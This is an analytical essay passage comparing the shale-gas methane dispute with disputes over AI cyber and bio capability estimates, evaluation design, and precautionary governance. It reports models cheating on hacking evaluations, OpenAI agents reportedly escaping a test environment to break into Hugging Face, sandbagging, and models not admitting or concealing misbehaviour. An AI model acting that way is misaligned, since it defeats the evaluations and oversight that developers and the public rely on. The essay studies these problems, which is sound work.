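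After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. That estimate predates the evidence about bad advice. It may still be right, because participants have to complete all three tasks to succeed, and a better model may help with only some of them.

Conditions in the trial could bias its result in either direction. Participants had an equipped laboratory and supplied materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also attempted each task separately, without having to combine them into a complete project. On the other hand, they had 39 four-hour sessions and could not study the tasks between sessions, whereas an attacker might work for years. They also had little practice with AI. All participants received four hours of training, but 40% of the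 AI group never uploaded an image. Doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed.

Trials with novices are also weak evidence of how much AI would help trained scientists, who already have many of the physical skills that novices lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In mid-2026 there still seemed to be no published laboratory trial with experts. METR expects one to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

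### How close a trial comes to measurement

Active Site's trial resembles Allen's measurements at 27 gas wells. Each replaced an assumption with observations and found much less than the assumption implied. Both also depended on who took part, which was companies willing to open their sites in Allen's study and people with eight weeks to spare in Active Site's.

The trial was less direct than the methane study, though, because Allen's team measured methane itself, whereas Hong and colleagues measured success at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. Researchers can check whether success at one safe task predicts success at another, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but they still have to assume that it predicts success at the dangerous task.

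Averages may also mislead, as they did for methane, where 2% of the sites in one gas field produced half the emissions. The danger from AI may come mainly from a few unusually able and determined people. If one novice in 500 could succeed with AI but not without it, a group of 77 would have only a 14% chance of including such a person, and a single extra success would not be statistically significant. Adding more ordinary volunteers would reduce this problem only slowly. Recruiting people who already have some of the relevant skills would be more informative, but would also require more care about what the participants learn.

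## How much agreement on a low capability estimate is worth

MacKay and colleagues found methane losses above 7% of gas production in the Uinta basin and below 1% in the Haynesville. The national loss rate weights each basin by its output, so neither figure is the national rate, and a reading far above the rest may be an outlier.

A capability isn't an average. If a model can do something dangerous when someone sets it up well, it hardly matters that it failed with nine other setups. Its capability at a task is the best performance that any feasible method brings out:

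C = max over e of s(e)

Here e is an elicitation method, and s(e) is the model's true success rate with that method. The comparison with methane fails most seriously at this point, because a valid low score shows only that one method fell short, so it is a lower bound on the model's capability, C. If ten evaluators get 5% and an eleventh gets 60%, the average is 10%, but the model's capability is at least 60%.

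In 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness (the software around the model) then closed the gap, as Constantin reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026). The other 17 models' low results had agreed with one another but were a poor guide to what those models could do. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

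What counts as "feasible" depends on who is using the model, because a government can afford methods that an amateur can't. C can also rise after a model's release without any change to the model, as people find better ways to use it.

### What a pile of low scores can show

Low scores are still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If the evaluators' methods are independent, n low scores multiply the odds that the ability exists by 0.7^n. The last column of the table adds a 20% chance that a shared flaw, such as the same weak harness, would hide the ability from all the evaluators.

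| Number of low scores | Chance the model has the ability, independent methods | The same, with a possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 43% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 17% |

The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much the evidence depends on the scores being independent. Ten low scores from different methods are good evidence that the ability is absent. If the methods might share a blind spot, a hundred low scores are barely better evidence than ten, much as extra studies added little to the shale gas consensus when they shared data.

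Suppose that ten independent evaluators find nothing and an eleventh reports a success. If there is a 1% chance of a success being reported when the ability is absent, the eleventh result raises the probability that the ability is real from 3% to about 50%. A second team then repeats the eleventh evaluator's method. If that works 90% of the time when the ability is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, a second success raises the probability to about 94%, so one reproduced high result outweighs ten low ones.

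The reproduction matters because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with each of 20 methods, and an evaluator tries each method ten times. There is a 77% chance that at least one method will show a success rate of 30% or more. The evaluator can correct for this by running the highest-scoring method again and counting only the new attempts.

*ExploitBench* (2026) tests how well models can attack a browser component. Its main score is meant to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, so it combines everything the model achieved on a flaw in any of three runs. It reports the consistency of the runs separately.

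### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software first. The company described a leap in the model's ability to find flaws in software and to build exploits, which are attacks that use those flaws.

The first government tests supported a high estimate. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. It failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part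 of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI worded its conclusion as a lower bound, writing that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself. The model was still making progress when it reached its 100-million-token limit.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called Anthropic's published examples "a highlight reel" and objected that outsiders didn't know how often Mythos flagged sound code as faulty. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had extrapolated its count of "thousands" of severe flaws from 198 manual reviews. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported two studies in which small, openly available models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had shown. Other sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public, scored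 about as well as Mythos on many tests.

The first two complaints, about whether the high results were valid, are fair. The other two are about the gap between Mythos and other models, which is harder to establish than the level Mythos had reached. A few valid successes can show that a new model has an ability. Showing a leap also requires evidence that older models lacked it, and their low scores alone don't prove that.

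In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, without saying what the flaws were. The models found the right flaw in six of 54 attempts, and GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes and 20 turns, whereas Anthropic had described a much larger search with many workers and repeated tries. David and Gervais therefore don't claim that the models would fail under every form of elicitation. Their label "Claude Opus 4.7" for one of the models is also doubtful, because the identifier in their methods section belongs to a Claude Opus 4 version from May 2025.

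One of the sceptical studies came from AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding flaws. It showed the models the relevant piece of code and gave them hints. The two findings are compatible because small models can often recognise a flaw once someone points them at it, while even stronger ones usually miss it in a short search of a whole file. Neither result shows what the older models would have found with Anthropic's budget.

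*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and reached a different verdict on each skill. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploit building, and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months). On many of the tests where the two models had looked equal, their scores were close to the maximum, so those tests couldn't have shown a difference.

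The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, which has been heavily audited, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. AISLE says its own system then found six flaws that Mythos had missed, so Mythos's count was probably a poor measure of how many flaws were left to find.

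Some of the disagreement arose simply because evaluators had tested different versions of Mythos. Epoch AI found that some had tested an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while others had tested the stronger version that Anthropic gave to companies in April. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports AISI's results for a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

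The rise from three to six could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result matters more because no model had completed it before. Even for a single version, ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence of inability, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten 35% of the time. At 95% confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%.

### Every completed run

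By December the question had moved beyond whether models could attack a weakly defended network. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to see whether models could find a way in when nobody had planted one.

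AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the test to last much longer.

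Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, under the same conditions. Those conditions limit what the result shows about real networks. The table draws on the fuller list in Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Measures the model's ability, not what the public version would agree to do |
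| Automated protection, but no human or AI defenders | Made success easier |
| A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended | Made success easier by letting them skip part of the attack |
| One Windows protection off, and no security updates from September 2026 onwards | Probably made success easier |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear, because real networks have both more defences and more weak points |
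| No human guidance, and a limited budget | Made success harder |

The setup error is the most awkward condition, because the models completed an easier task than the one AISI had designed. The successes still count, since the models had to get past hardened systems from where they started, but the runs don't show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point. AISI thought a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, so even 12 out of 12 doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do.

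OpenAI had already rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, and AISI said its results supported that rating. The results support the part of OpenAI's definition about new kinds of attack better than the part about many real critical systems, because AISI tested the models on only one simulated network.

A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, got results for GPT-6 Astra that look less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well the model found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, but none of the Elite ones. (GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also none of the Elite challenges.) This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because C is specific to a task, and a model can succeed at Zero Energy while failing every Elite challenge.

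GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy, but its results there are also only a lower bound on what it can do. AISI therefore has stronger evidence for what the Astra models can do than for how much more capable they are than Sol.

### High scores that are wrong

The argument for trusting the highest score holds only if that score is valid. A score can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers in training, the grader was too lenient, or the test left out whatever makes the real task hard. In 2026 the best-documented problem was cheating, where a model reaches the goal in a way the test's rules forbid.

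*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much cheating can inflate models' scores. The company ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 records. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Models cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system. Stern warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings.

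An earlier government audit found cheating in only 0.3% of records from the Cybench puzzles. The difference may be due to the models, the internet access or how thoroughly the auditors checked, but it means evaluators can't assume that a cheating rate from someone else's audit applies to their own tests.

AISI found attempts to cheat in all five models it examined. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read the transcripts behind its published results by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

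For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the answer completely. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally uses the first method, but it didn't consider any of these figures robust. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own score could not set an upper limit on Sol's capabilities, so METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

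Cheating rates also differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

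If a model passes a share P of its runs and cheats in a share r, its honest passes make up between P − r and P of all runs. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each pass 70% of their runs on some test, and cheat as often as they did in Gray Swan's scenarios. Honest passes would then make up 69% to 70% of Astra's runs, but anywhere from 7% to 70% of Flash's. This is a large assumption, because Gray Swan's scenarios aren't hacking tests, but the example shows that two models' equal scores can deserve different amounts of trust.

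Cheating on a hacking test invalidates the score, but it can itself be evidence of hacking ability. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Blind spots that evaluators share

Evaluators of a new model can be less independent than they appear. Anthropic limited access to Mythos. AISI tested it, as did the *ExploitBench* team under an agreement with Anthropic, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that other outside researchers generally had to use public models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model, some of its own benchmark scores and a setup guide written for outside assessors. Such a guide probably helps by raising everyone's scores, but if every outside assessor follows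 it, they will all miss whatever its authors missed.

Test results can agree on a wrong estimate without anyone making a mistake, as the comparison of Mythos with GPT-5.5 shows. Several tests scored the models about equally, but Epoch AI traced much of that agreement to nearly saturated tests and the use of an early version of Mythos. More results of the same kind would have strengthened the wrong impression.

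If a model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them (a form of sandbagging), every evaluator would underestimate its capabilities, and changing the evaluator or the task set may not help. The correlation between the evaluators' errors could be close to 1.

There is some evidence that models have the first part of this ability. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Forkast reports that in one sandbagging test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted and adapt to it. In about 70% of those samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring, so its strategy didn't work.

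That is modestly reassuring about Sol, though a model that guesses better would be more of a problem. It also isn't evidence that Sol hid a dangerous capability. So far, models caught gaming tests have mostly raised their scores, as in the cheating studies. But such cases may be overrepresented, because inflated scores are easier to detect. A reviewer who reads every success will often notice that the model copied the answer, but may not be able to tell a deliberate failure from a real one.

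Asking a model whether it failed deliberately doesn't solve this problem. When AISI asked models about their cheating, their answers did not reliably acknowledge it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. There is little reason to expect more truthful answers about deliberate failure. METR also warned that future models might show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they had learned to hide it, and that a normal pre-release test could not distinguish this from a real improvement.

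### Why risk still depends on averages

Capability is a maximum, but the amount of harm depends on what many people do with the model and whom they attack. A rough formula for cyberattacks is

expected successes = sum over users of (attempts × success rate with that user's methods × chance that the defences fail)

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with the best methods and 5% with ordinary ones, before allowing for defences. Skilled groups making 100 attempts would expect 80 successes, and ordinary users making 1,000 attempts would expect 50. The low scores are useful because they describe what most users will get. But if someone releases the best method as a free tool, the ordinary users' expected total rises from 50 to 800, so a risk estimate based on typical scores can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

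Defences vary at least as much. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that human testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency gained deep access to two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. AISI's Zero Energy result therefore doesn't give a success rate against real companies, some of which would notice an attack that others would miss.

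For the same reason, a lack of disasters is weak evidence about capability. Epoch AI mentions the argument that Mythos can't be very dangerous, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and its release led to no catastrophe. But good defences, safeguards on the public model or a shortage of capable people who want to cause harm could each explain the lack of catastrophe, and any of these can change while the model stays the same.

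## Deciding before the disagreement is settled

In April 2012, the EPA issued final rules for new gas wells, while published estimates of the gas lost in completing a shale well still differed by a factor of ten. The rules required crews to capture the gas at most newly fractured wells from January 2015. Until then crews could flare it, which gave manufacturers time to build more of the scarce capture equipment. Crews at exploratory and low-pressure wells could keep flaring after that date.

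The EPA didn't need to know the methane loss rate to write the rules, because they formally limited volatile organic compounds, which come up with the gas and help form smog. The rules also made sense on either side's estimate. If the critics were right that companies already captured more than 90% of the gas, most companies were already complying and the rules would cost them little. If Howarth and colleagues were right that crews vented large volumes, selling the captured gas would bring in slightly more than the equipment cost at an average well, by the EPA's figures.

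Capture cost more than it was worth only where little gas came up and crews would otherwise have vented it. With a tenth of the volume the EPA assumed, sales would bring in about $3,500, leaving a net cost of about $30,000. Capture would then keep about 15 tonnes of methane out of the air at about $65 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, measured over 100 years. That is more than double the value the US government then put on a tonne of carbon dioxide. The exemption for low-pressure wells covered many of these cases.

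In 2010, the EPA had also ordered gas companies to report their emissions every year. Industry groups challenged that rule in a federal appeals court in 2011, and the agency let companies use substitutes for some of the required measurements in the first year. Resisting a capture rule saves a company the cost of the equipment, but resisting a reporting rule also prolongs the disagreement, because the reports could help end it.

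### The pause on gas exports

The dispute resumed over exports of liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled to a liquid so that tankers can carry it. In autumn 2023 Howarth circulated a draft paper on American exports, and campaigners against new export terminals cited it widely. In January 2024 the Biden administration paused decisions on new applications to export to countries without a free-trade agreement. It said the Energy Department's economic and environmental analyses were about five years old and needed updating. Existing approvals stayed in force, so the pause delayed future terminals without cutting current exports.

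Howarth published the final version that October. He put the footprint of exported gas at 160 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule, 33% more than coal over 20 years. Critics repeated two objections from 2011, to using a 20-year period and to comparing the fuels per unit of heat. If a gas plant is 51% efficient and a coal plant 37%, the ratio of gas's footprint to coal's falls from 1.33 per unit of heat to 0.97 per unit of electricity, so the two fuels are almost equal even over 20 years.

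The Energy Department asked what the gas would replace. Its study, published in December 2024, suggested that additional American exports would displace more renewable energy than coal and slightly raise global emissions. In the same month, the consultancy S&P Global concluded nearly the opposite, that fossil fuels from other countries would fill about 85% of the gap if the United States stopped expanding its exports. Measuring methane leaks could not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about energy markets decades ahead.

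By then the pause no longer had legal force, because a federal judge in Louisiana had blocked it in July 2024 after sixteen states sued. President Trump ordered the department to resume its reviews on his first day in office in January 2025. In May, after taking comments on the December study, the department concluded that more exports were in the public interest. The evidence on methane had barely changed between the two administrations' decisions.

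American law also favoured approval. The Natural Gas Act requires the department to approve exports unless it finds them to be against the public interest, so unresolved doubts about their effect on the climate count in the exporter's favour.

In April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for sending its greenhouse gas inventory to the United Nations. The EPA had prepared the inventory but didn't submit it, and the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a copy under freedom of information law and published it. In September the EPA proposed to end emissions reporting for most companies and to suspend it for most oil and gas operations until 2034. By comparing the inventory with their own measurements, researchers had found that it understated methane. Some satellite estimates also use it as a starting point. Without it, researchers would have a harder time showing which sources the official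 methods miss.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 put the burden of proof the other way round. The company had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, while saying that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

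Anthropic had been preparing for this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require the protections, but the company expected later models to be increasingly likely to need them. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed Level 4 protections, so it was unsure only whether the model needed Level 3.

The protections came in two parts. The first is a set of classifiers, smaller models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. They are meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's refusals and draw out long chains of useful instructions, not to keep someone from learning a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere. The second is more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the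 trained model. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that copying such large files takes long enough for someone to notice.

Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and said the classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded the model was below the threshold. Precautions like this one are the easiest to defend under uncertainty because they are narrow, fairly cheap and reversible. Withholding the model altogether would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence.

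By the end of that year, OpenAI was similarly planning as though each of its new models could pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

### OpenAI's more expensive precautions

OpenAI's precautions in 2026 were far more burdensome. On 18 August the company said it had preliminary evidence that the Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the model it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its reasons included the evidence on Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In September it held back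 another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described that decision as part of a wider push to slow development until safety measures caught up.

OpenAI then began to require evidence of safety before work could continue. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous as those industries about AI models, which behave in new ways as they become more capable.

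OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

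During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring what it does, because the company doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Isolation is useful whichever estimate of the model's capabilities is right, just as gas capture is useful whichever estimate of leakage is right, although a very capable model may find a way out.

The model is no longer isolated once employees start to use it for their work. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. The document lists third-party testing of the most capable models under public release, so employees may have been using a model for some time before an outside evaluator produces a higher estimate.

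OpenAI also has options between full release and no release. It gives vetted security specialists and life scientists access to stronger capabilities through separate programmes. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree about whether to publish a safety incident, but only advises the company's leadership on capability findings.

### When a minority estimate is enough

Neither company published a calculation behind these decisions, but the basic rule for such a choice is simple. Let p be the probability that the high estimate is right, H the harm that a safeguard would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguard, including any benefits lost. If the safeguard prevents nothing when the low estimate is right, it is worth adopting when

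p × H > C

The break-even probability is C/H. If a safeguard costs a hundredth of the harm it might prevent, a 1% chance is enough.

The probability that the ability is real isn't the share of evaluators who reported the high result. In the invented case of ten low scores and one success, that probability was 50%. If a second team then tries the successful method and fails, the probability falls to about 10%, assuming the same 90% and 5% success rates as before.

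Suppose a model with the disputed ability would cause $1,000 million of harm if its developer released it without safeguards. The developer has three options. All numbers are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Option | Cost | Harm prevented if the high estimate is right | Expected harm prevented at p = 10% | Net benefit | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | 5 | 300 | 30 | 25 | 1.7% |
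| Release to vetted users only | 45 | 600 | 60 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Withhold for six months | 300 | 1,000 | 100 | −200 | 30% |

A 10% chance easily justifies the filter but doesn't come close to justifying a six-month delay. It also justifies release to vetted users if the alternative is doing nothing. But release to vetted users costs $40 million more than the filter and prevents $300 million more harm, so it is the better choice only if p is above 13%. Withholding the model is better than release to vetted users only if p is above 64%.

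People who disagree about p, the chance that the high estimate is right, can still agree on what to do. Someone who puts it at 3% and someone who puts it at 60% should both want at least the filter. They need to settle their disagreement only if they are considering something more expensive.

The gas rules are an extreme case because, by the EPA's figures, C was slightly negative for an average well, so capture was worthwhile whatever the value of p. The export pause is harder to judge because people disagreed even about the sign of H. If the gas would mostly have replaced coal, stopping exports would have increased emissions.

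### One alarming study

The obvious objection is that a single study could halt anything if it describes a large enough disaster, no matter how much ordinary evidence there is against it. If someone claims that a model could cause $1 trillion of harm, a 0.1% probability of that harm is enough to justify spending $1 billion to prevent it.

Part of the answer is to test the claim before committing to an expensive response. In the example, one failed reproduction cut the probability from 50% to 10%, and a successful one would have raised it above 90%. A developer can adopt the cheap safeguard immediately and set any more expensive one to expire unless a second team confirms the result. H also needs checking, because it counts only the harm that the particular safeguard would prevent. Withholding a model prevents little harm if a rival has already released an equally capable one.

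This doesn't fully remove the objection. If the possible harm is enormous, the rule recommends expensive action even at a low probability. That seems right, since people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. But nobody can measure the chance or the size of an unprecedented disaster very well, so whoever supplies those numbers largely controls the decision. The evaluators who report a high capability therefore shouldn't be the only ones to estimate the harm.

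### The price of waiting

Delay does harm too. While a developer withholds a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people defending hospitals and banks can't use it either. A buyer may burn coal while a government holds up gas exports. These losses belong in C, and they can be larger than the harm avoided. Leaving them out makes the rule favour precaution almost every time.

But the cost of a delay depends on its length. In the example, withholding the model costs about $12 million a week. Suppose a two-week test, costing about $23 million in delay, could show for certain which estimate is right. It would have a 10% chance of confirming the danger, in which case withholding the model for six months would have a net benefit of $700 million. Otherwise the developer would release the model without restrictions. The expected benefit of testing is therefore $70 million minus $23 million,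 or $47 million, compared with $25 million from simply adding the filter. This makes the two-week delay worthwhile, even though withholding the model for six months without the test isn't.

No real test is that reliable, and each flaw in a test lowers the value of waiting for its result. Still, the calculation supports short pauses with a definite test at the end, as with Astra in August, when the company had its answer within two weeks. The export pause had no such test. Its study took almost a year and was meant to predict how other countries would respond to cheaper gas.

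The rule also assumes that whoever decides cares about all the costs and harms. A developer pays most of C, but most of H falls on other people. If the developer in the example expected to bear only 5% of the harm, the filter would be worth $15 million to it instead of $300 million when the high estimate is right. Its break-even probability would rise from 1.7% to 33%. A developer could reason carefully, use honest numbers and still do far too little, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check both its estimate and its decision.

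### Who can check a developer's estimate

In the United States, some outside checks are voluntary and others are required by state law.

| Arrangement | Main requirements | Outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal safety team, external auditor, controls and board review | Auditor, to be hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Federal review under the June 2026 order | Voluntary access to the most advanced models before release | Government review for up to a month |
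| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | None required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Independent auditor |

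SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed that, besides hiring an auditor, they would have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

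Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise on 31 December before anyone has checked any capability estimates.

The federal review might provide a stronger check, because it happens before release. Newsday reported that it covers national security risks and is voluntary for developers. But the government kept the details confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Unless he does, outsiders can't tell what happens when government testers and a developer disagree.

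California's law has more detailed reporting duties than the other state law that deals mainly with transparency. A large developer must publish how it assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and summarise the results when it releases a new model. It must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice.

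The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception protects developers that make honest mistakes, but it also means a developer can publish a low estimate based on weak elicitation without breaking this rule, as long as its belief was reasonable.

Illinois goes furthest, with a law signed in July 2026 that the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An annual audit will often come too late to affect a release, since developers now publish new models every few months. It could still show that a company has been underestimating its models and lead the company to test the next one differently.

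Neither California's law nor New York's has a procedure for conflicting capability findings, and the deadlines announced under the White House accord don't include one. An audit can reveal a disagreement, but someone still has to decide which estimate to apply to the model until it is settled. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes that decision, even though the company's own estimate is the one being challenged.
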